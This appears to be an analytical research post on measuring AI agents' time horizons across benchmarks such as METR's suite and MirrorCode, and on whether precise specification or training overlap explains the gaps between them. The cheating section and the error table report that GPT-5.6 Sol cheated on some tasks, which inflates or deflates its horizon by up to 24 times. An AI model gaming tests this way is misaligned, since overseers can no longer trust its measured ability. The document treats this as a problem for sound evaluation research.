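METR considers its choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling decisions. It estimates the effect by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The resulting 95% intervals usually extend by about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the best models. After METR enlarged its suite in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times. Lee quotes a post in which METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement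 is extremely noisy.

Comparing two models on the same suite is somewhat more reliable than comparing horizons between suites, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both models' horizons. Between suites, if each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the ratio of the horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7.

The typical length of a suite's tasks also matters. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. When it calculated a separate horizon for each benchmark, most were within about a factor of ten of the same model's overall horizon, and benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons. Some of that may reflect real differences in ability, so a factor of ten is an upper limit on the effect of task length. The pattern is still a reason for caution when comparing a suite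 of two-minute tasks with one of two-week projects.

### Cheating, token limits and agent software

METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show the largest scoring effect so far. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which it cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do, so neither is a good measure of ability. Leaving such attempts out wouldn't solve the problem either. If the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, the remaining attempts will be on easier tasks.

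The longer figures are also extrapolations. With a slope of 0.6, the three horizons imply success rates of 30%, 68% and 87% on a 30-hour task, about the longest in METR's suite. A model with a horizon of either 71 or 270 hours would therefore usually pass even the longest tasks, and the suite has no harder ones to show where it would start to fail.

Epoch AI's checks appear to prevent cheating on *MirrorCode*. If METR counts cheating as failure, a model that often cheats on METR's suite could have a much shorter horizon there, even if it could have completed the tasks honestly. The horizon also depends on the standard for accepting honest work. On SWE-bench Verified, replacing tests with maintainers' review shortened Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon by a factor of three to seven.

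The effect of token limits is less clear. Epoch AI now allows more than 1,000 times as many tokens as METR did in September 2025, but there is no estimate of how much this changes horizons. With a slope of 0.6, if a higher limit turned a quarter of the failed attempts at tasks near a model's horizon into successes, the horizon would become 1.8 times as long. For it to become ten times as long, about three quarters of those attempts would have to succeed.

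Letting models work for longer could raise their measured time horizons on large programming projects, where they keep finding and repairing errors for days. This seems unlikely on *OSWorld 2.0*, where GPT-5.5 did about as well with 150 steps as with 500.

Different agent software might help a model by giving it better tools or reminding it to check its work. METR's switch to new evaluation software in January had a small effect, which is mildly reassuring, but METR was replacing one general-purpose system with another. Software designed for a particular kind of work could make a bigger difference.

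### What a horizon doesn't measure

Some apparent gaps come from misreading what a time horizon measures. Kwa warns in a January note that it isn't the length of time an AI can work independently, so an agent that runs for 19 days hasn't shown a 19-day horizon.

It is also unsafe to delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially when reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 98% horizon of eight minutes. Even that figure is unreliable because it depends largely on results from longer tasks.

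Kwa says METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly. It has 228 in total. Even if a model passed all 300 tasks in a range, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Also, if 2% of the tasks were faulty and impossible to complete, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

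People fail long tasks too, so the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with human reliability instead of a fixed percentage. It defines the horizon as the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than METR's baseliners. This measure is extremely unstable because human and model success rates both fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small shift in either can greatly change the length at which they cross. One version of the post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

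Kwa also warns that doubling a horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix. To calculate how much time a model saves, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the task themselves.

Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data can't distinguish between the two.

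### Could these errors explain the gaps?

The way task times are measured can produce a small gap between suites even if a model is equally capable on both. GPT-5's time horizon is about 5.5 times as long on METR's suite as on SWE-bench Verified, but four timed baselines suggest that on SWE-bench's easiest tasks, newcomers take about eight times as long as the annotators estimated.

The gap between METR's suite and *OSWorld 2.0* is harder to attribute to measurement. Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is about 42 times Opus 4.7's horizon of roughly 17 minutes on computer use. Using METR's lowest figure in the table above, 5 hours 20 minutes, reduces the ratio to about 19. If the human times for *OSWorld 2.0* were also too short by a factor of 2.3, the ratio would still be about eight.

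The same corrections widen the gap with *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for gotree is 80 hours, which is about seven times Opus 4.6's published horizon and 15 times the corrected one. Errors in METR's horizon therefore can't easily explain both gaps, since a shorter horizon narrows one and widens the other. However, *MirrorCode*'s human times are guesses and could themselves be several times too high or too low.

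The table compares each source of error with gaps of different sizes. "Not alone" means that the source could produce a gap of that size only in combination with another error in the same direction.

| Source of error | Likely size | Gap of 2 times | Gap of 10 times | Gap of 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' times on one suite, newcomers' on the other | 5 to 18 times | Yes | Yes | Not alone |
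| Baseliners who are all too fast or too slow | 2.3 times | Yes | Not alone | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 1.3 to 1.5 times | Not alone | No | No |
| Random errors in task lengths | About 1.4 times for the best models, possibly 2.5 | Possibly | No | No |
| Shape of the curve, at 50% success | Up to 1.5 times | Not alone | No | No |
| Shape of the curve, at 80% success | 2 times according to METR, 10 according to Moss | Yes | Disputed | No |
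| Flat difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes | Up to 15 times in human time | Yes | Yes | Not alone |
| Choice of tasks | About 2 times, more near the suite's limit | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| A 50% horizon compared with an 80% horizon | 4 to 6 times | Yes | Not alone | No |
| Tests on one suite, expert review on the other | 3 to 7 times | Yes | Not alone | No |
| Counting cheating as success or failure | At least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
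| Different token limits | Not measured | Possibly | Only if most failures come from the limit | Unlikely |

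## Precise specification or training overlap: how to tell them apart

Measurement errors could explain many of the smaller gaps between suites, but they explain the largest ones less well. The two main explanations for what remains are that precise specification makes tasks easier for models, and that models have had far more training on precisely specified tasks. If precision lengthens horizons, anyone can get more out of a model by writing clearer instructions and better tests. But clearer instructions won't help much with work that developers haven't trained the model to do if training is the cause.

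### Repairing mistakes before they accumulate

The case for precise specification as the cause of a long horizon is strongest when the model can also check its progress, as it can when it rebuilds a program, and repair mistakes before they spoil later work. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps. Its chance of getting through n steps without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about one half at 69 steps. If tests let the model find and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of avoiding one doesn't fall to one half until about 693 steps. Its horizon is about ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

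If this is right, task length matters less on *MirrorCode* because the model keeps correcting its errors until almost none remain. This would also explain why models stall on the NanoGPT speedrun, where feedback is exact but doesn't identify a mistake they could fix.

A simpler argument for specification is that much of the work of solving a problem is usually done by the time someone can write down exactly what a solution must do. Many research questions have no such criteria because nobody yet knows what the answer would look like. But a precise specification should make a task quicker for people too, so it lengthens a model's horizon only if it helps models more than people.

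### Practice at whatever a program can check

The rival explanation is that models do better on precise tasks because they have practised them far more than any others, since precise tasks are easy to turn into training exercises. On this explanation, precision itself does not make a task especially easy for models.

Training overlap explains some results that precise specification doesn't. Adding page numbers to a document is a clear goal with a visible result, yet in 2025 models had far shorter horizons on such computer-use tasks than on software. METR mentions that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes, although success is easy to check. That result may have more to do with the model's lack of a body than with its lack of practice, but a clear goal still wasn't enough to produce a long horizon.

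Training could also explain why long tasks are harder for models in general. Short exercises take less work to write, and a developer can fit more of them into the same training budget, so models have probably been trained much less on long ones. Rebuilding programs would be an exception, because existing software provides ready-made long exercises.

The two explanations are hard to separate because any task that a program can grade can also be used for training. According to Thomas Kwa, any gradable tasks METR writes will overestimate real-world performance to some degree unless they are more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

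Comparing existing suites therefore can't settle the question. It is like trying to find out whether sun or water makes plants grow in a garden where only the sunny beds get water. The way benchmark developers choose tasks may make this worse. Kwa says that METR, like most of them, mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Such tasks probably resemble the work that AI developers are already training models to do.

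### A constant chance of failure

A third hypothesis needs neither precision nor practice. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested, in response to Kwa and colleagues' paper, that a model might have the same chance of failing in each stretch of a task, however long it has been working. Longer tasks would then be harder only because they contain more stretches. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

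p = 2^(−t/h)

For a ten-hour horizon, this differs from METR's curve mostly on long tasks:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 88% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 80 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, so success falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies. If METR's curve described a single model with a ten-hour horizon working through one long task, the model's risk of failing in the next hour would be about 10% after one hour, 4% after ten and under 2% after 40.

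The simplest version of the hypothesis is therefore wrong, but a weaker version could still be true if each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. Most failures at short lengths would then come from tasks with high rates, and most successes at long lengths would come from tasks with low rates.

Even then, the hypothesis doesn't explain why horizons differ between suites. Under it, they can differ only if an hour of human work takes the model fewer steps on one suite than on another, or if the model is less likely to leave a lasting error at each step. The main explanations already cover the second possibility, since practice prevents mistakes and feedback lets the model repair them.

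Other hypotheses about long tasks have similar limits:

- Long tasks may take a model into unfamiliar territory. After hours of work it is reading mostly its own output, and a text full of mistakes may lead it to make more. In its simplest form, this predicts a risk of failure that rises with time, which is the opposite of what METR's curve suggests.
- Long tasks may need specialist knowledge. METR's longest tasks include cryptography and machine learning, but models know a lot about both, so this is more likely to matter in other kinds of work.
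- Long tasks require planning, such as deciding when to abandon an approach. Models often persist with one that is failing. A list of failed tests removes some of this difficulty, because it also serves as a list of what to do next.
- Long tasks may be vaguer. Writing a ten-line function leaves little to interpretation, but a month-long project usually involves finding out what other people want. Length and vagueness would then be hard to separate in ordinary work, even if they have separate effects.

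### Where the predictions differ

The two main explanations make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed one feature of a suite and left everything else alone:

| Change | If precision and feedback matter | If training overlap matters |
|---|---|---|
| New programs, specified just as precisely | Little change | A large drop if models memorised the old ones, little change if they practised on similar ones |
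| Vague instructions for a familiar task | A large drop | A small drop, since the model can fill in what is missing |
| Tests hidden during the attempt, with the same final scoring | A large drop | Little change |
| An unfamiliar programming language | A small drop, since error messages help the model correct itself | A large drop |

The most obvious test is to give models new programs. If their horizons stayed the same, that would rule out memorisation, but either precise specification or practice on similar tasks could still explain the result. Unfamiliar languages and vague versions of familiar tasks separate these two explanations much better, and researchers have tried both tests.

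### What vague instructions cost

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified without the important details. The code and the tests stayed the same. Models worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to question a simulated user who had the full text. All six models did best with the full issue and worst with the summary alone.

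The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be roughly converted into time horizons. It resolved 39.6% of the issues when it could ask questions, about 80% of its rate with the full issue, which was therefore about 50%. Asking questions improved no model's results by more than 74%, so its rate with the summary alone was at least 23%. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a fall from 50% to 23% makes the horizon about four times shorter.

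That drop is probably larger than ordinary vagueness would cause. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue, and they gave models in the full condition the developers' discussion as well as the issue.

Part of the loss came from models not asking for missing details. When questions were optional, Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, even when the prompt said that its success depended on having all the details. When required to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full issue. Failing for lack of information is a different problem from being unable to do the work.

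*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from removing one or two pieces of information, such as the goal or the location of a file, from tasks that models could already do. On tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of software tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the originals within three attempts, but 60.5% after one deletion and 38.7% after two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, these rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%.

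The size of that drop means little, because Pu and colleagues chose the 100 altered tasks partly by how agents had done on them in trial runs. Half of the tasks were ones that agents had failed every time. The recovery is more informative, since it suggests that the missing facts caused most of the failures.

It also matters whether the goals or the constraints are vague. In *AM-Bench* (2026), missing or ambiguous goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Missing or ambiguous constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points because models broke the unstated rules. Vague constraints would therefore hardly change a time horizon based on completed tasks, but would greatly shorten one that required compliance. In some of the failures with vague goals, the model stopped to ask for information, which an employer might prefer to a wrong guess.

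None of these experiments reports how long people needed for the vague versions, so they show that vagueness hurts models but not whether it hurts them more than people. Vagueness would help explain why horizons differ between suites only if it did.

### The same problems in Brainfuck

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) kept the goals precise and varied how familiar the programming language was. It gave five models 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. Python has about 685,000 tagged projects on GitHub, while the esoteric languages Brainfuck and Shakespeare have about 2,000 and 11.

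Feedback helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 could see its program's actual and expected output and had up to five attempts, its score rose from 2.5% to 11.2% in Befunge-98 and from 2.5% to 6.2% in Brainfuck. It scored zero in Whitespace with or without feedback. A precise goal and good feedback evidently aren't enough when a model is barely proficient in the language.

This is the most dramatic evidence for training overlap, but it exaggerates the effect. Brainfuck has only eight commands and a strip of memory cells, so even a fluent programmer would take far longer to sort a list in it than in Python. If a problem takes five minutes in Python and five hours in Brainfuck, a model with a one-hour horizon should do much worse in Brainfuck even if familiarity has no effect. Sharma and Chopra's results also suggest that scarcity doesn't fully explain the models' performance, since they did better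 in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, although Befunge-98 has about 24 times fewer tagged projects.

Familiarity is a matter of degree, since a language can be new to a model but similar to one it knows. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a terse relative of Python, in which a few worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the five languages they tested, examples added 0.8 points on average. A rare but ordinary language, such as Ada on the *MirrorCode* leaderboard, would be a fairer test than Brainfuck because it shouldn't slow an experienced programmer nearly as much.

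Evidence from new versions of familiar tasks suggests a smaller effect. When Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, pass rates fell by an amount that would make the time horizon 1.3 to 2 times shorter for a model with an initial pass rate near 50%. Disguising a project prevents a model from using some of what it remembers about that project but doesn't remove the benefit of its practice at fixing Python bugs, so this estimate covers only memorisation.

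### Does practice carry over?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of practice without seeing the models' training data. They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

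They then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one test and 600,000 maths problems for the other. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little, which erased the newer models' advantage. The newer models had presumably already had similar practice.

Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no clear advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, as originally written. They pulled ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, so they had apparently practised the format rather than the questions.

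These models are several years old, and the questions take people minutes at most, so we can infer little about week-long projects from the size of the effect. But the method could work there too. If two models have very different horizons on *MirrorCode*, giving both the same practice at rebuilding programs would show how much of the difference came from practice.

The other half of the overlap explanation is that practice on checkable tasks doesn't help much elsewhere. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved competition maths problems, and a program checked its answers, as in RLVR. Another, trained with the same algorithm, answered open-ended requests, and a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, scored its replies.

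| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Maths practice improved coding as much as any other training did, although the maths problems involved almost no programming. It improved open-ended replies much less than direct practice did. More of it may not help, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Practice therefore carried over easily between checkable subjects but only partly to work without a clear check. The overlap explanation depends on this pattern.

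The last row doesn't fit that explanation well, however. Practice on open-ended requests improved maths and code about as much as practice on maths did, so models don't seem to need checkable exercises to get better at checkable tasks. This may be because the model had already learned a lot of maths and code from its original training text, and almost any further training brought it out.

The open-ended scores may also be unreliable, because another language model judged the replies and may have scored them much as the reward model would. All the tasks were short, so Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern holds for projects that take days.

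Researchers are also finding ways to train models on open-ended tasks that programs could not previously check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes a way to turn such tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, two models trained this way scored on average 2.6 and 3.29 points higher than models trained conventionally on human preferences. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) embeds open-ended tasks in an artificial setting with a hidden answer that a program can check against. If developers adopt such methods and time horizons on vague tasks then catch up with those on precise ones, training overlap will look like a better explanation than precise specification, because the vague tasks will be as vague as before.

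### Four experiments

One direct test would be to write a precise and a vague version of each task and time people on both. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is a good model for writing the two versions. Its benchmark varies how clear the instructions are in 69 families of tasks about running software systems, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same.

The model must still be able to find out what the vague version requires, perhaps from an old email or by asking a simulated client. Otherwise the researcher has made the task impossible. Different people should attempt the two versions, since anyone who has done the precise one already knows what the vague one requires.

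The second experiment would remove feedback but keep the goal and the scoring the same. On *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI could let the model study the original program as much as it likes but stop it from running its own code, then score the result with the usual hidden tests. People would also have to work without running their code, since they rely on it too. Taking away the original program wouldn't be a suitable test, because its behaviour is also part of the specification.

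If the model's horizon fell from weeks to hours while people slowed down only slightly, feedback would explain much of *MirrorCode*'s advantage. The result would still be slightly ambiguous, because a model that always had feedback in training has never practised working without it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran a different experiment, rescoring agents on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests. This changed which patches counted as correct, but not what the model could check while writing them. The score of one agent that used Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, enough to make a horizon about 2.4 times shorter.

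A third experiment would compare models' performance on public programs and on unpublished ones of similar size, function and human completion time. Companies have plenty of private software that models can't have memorised. This comparison would be more reliable than *MirrorCode*'s memorisation screen, which can miss code that a model remembers only in outline. Like any test on new programs, though, it couldn't rule out the possibility that models do well because they practised on similar programs in training.

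To test the effect of practice, researchers need to control what a model trains on. They could take an open-weight model, whose weights they can download and train, and measure its time horizons on several families of precise and vague tasks. They could then train one copy only on rebuilding programs, another only on a different precise family, and a third on vague tasks scored by experts or a reward model. If practice matters most, each copy's horizon should grow mainly on the family it trained on. If precision matters most, every copy should have longer horizons on the precise families than on the vague ones, including precise families it never trained on.

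The training tasks must not contain disguised copies of the test tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks for this by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that mean the same thing in different words.

Open-weight models may be too weak to complete week-long tasks, but the experiment needs only the ratios between horizons. A larger problem is that the original training of most open-weight models isn't public either, so they won't start with equal practice on every family. Measuring horizons before and after the extra training partly solves this.

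Researchers can also look for patterns in existing results, which takes fewer resources. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses 51,000 tasks to relate agents' success to properties of the issue text, the code and the required fix. With so many tasks, researchers can compare vague and clear issues that need similar fixes. But people may write vague reports when they don't understand a bug, so the vague issues could be harder for reasons other than their wording.

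### A two-by-two example

The most useful results would come from varying precision and familiarity together. Suppose researchers measured these (invented) horizons for one model:

| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| Vague | 20 hours | 10 hours |

Making a task precise multiplies the horizon by five, whether the task is familiar (20 to 100 hours) or new (10 to 50). Familiarity from training overlap doubles it, whether the task is precise or vague. Together, the two factors produce the whole tenfold gap between vague, new tasks (10 hours) and precise, familiar ones (100 hours). Existing suites often differ in both respects, so comparing them shows the tenfold gap but not how much each factor contributes.

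The factors won't always separate so neatly. Practice might teach a model how to use tests well, so that precision helps it more on familiar tasks. Or the model might remember enough about a familiar task to fill in whatever vague instructions leave out, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues observed with Qwen 3 Coder. All three cases below have the same tenfold gap between the corners:

| | Separate effects | Practice makes precision more useful | Memory makes up for vagueness |
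|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and familiar | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Precise and new | 50 hours | 25 hours | 50 hours |
| Vague and familiar | 20 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours |
| Vague and new | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Effect of precision on familiar tasks | 5 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| Effect of precision on new tasks | 5 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Effect of familiarity on precise tasks | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
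| Effect of familiarity on vague tasks | 2 times | 2 times | 5 times |

When precise specification and training overlap interact, the share of the gap that comes from specification depends on how familiar the code is. If models can fill in vague instructions from memory, for example, precision might only double the horizon on well-known public code but make it five times as long on new work. *Ambig-SWE* may have underestimated how much vagueness hurts performance, because its issues are public and models have seen many of the fixes.

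Researchers would also have to correct for vagueness that slows people down. Suppose each vague version takes people twice as long as the precise one, and the first table used the precise version's human time for both. A vague task listed at 20 hours would then take people 40, so the horizons in the bottom row should be 40 and 20 hours. Specification would account for a factor of 2.5 instead of 5.

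The uncorrected factor of five is still useful for deciding whether clearer instructions are worth writing, because it measures how much larger a job the model could then complete. But researchers need the corrected figure to explain gaps between suites, because the human times on a vague suite already include the time people spend working out what to do.

The correction can reverse the result. METR deliberately made a messier version of just one task. People took more than twice as long on it as on the original, yet o1 succeeded more often. With a slope of 0.6, o1's success rates imply a horizon nearly five times as long on the messy version, although one task is far too few to estimate a horizon.

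These experiments would need more tasks than most long suites have. With the same slope, halving a 50% horizon lowers success at the original length from 50% to 35%. Researchers would need about 180 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fivefold reduction in the horizon lowers success to 20%, which would take only about 35 tasks per group to detect. Testing precise and vague versions of the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the same program can't be both familiar and new to one model. *MirrorCode* has 25 programs, so researchers could use it to detect a very large effect of familiarity but would probably miss a twofold one.
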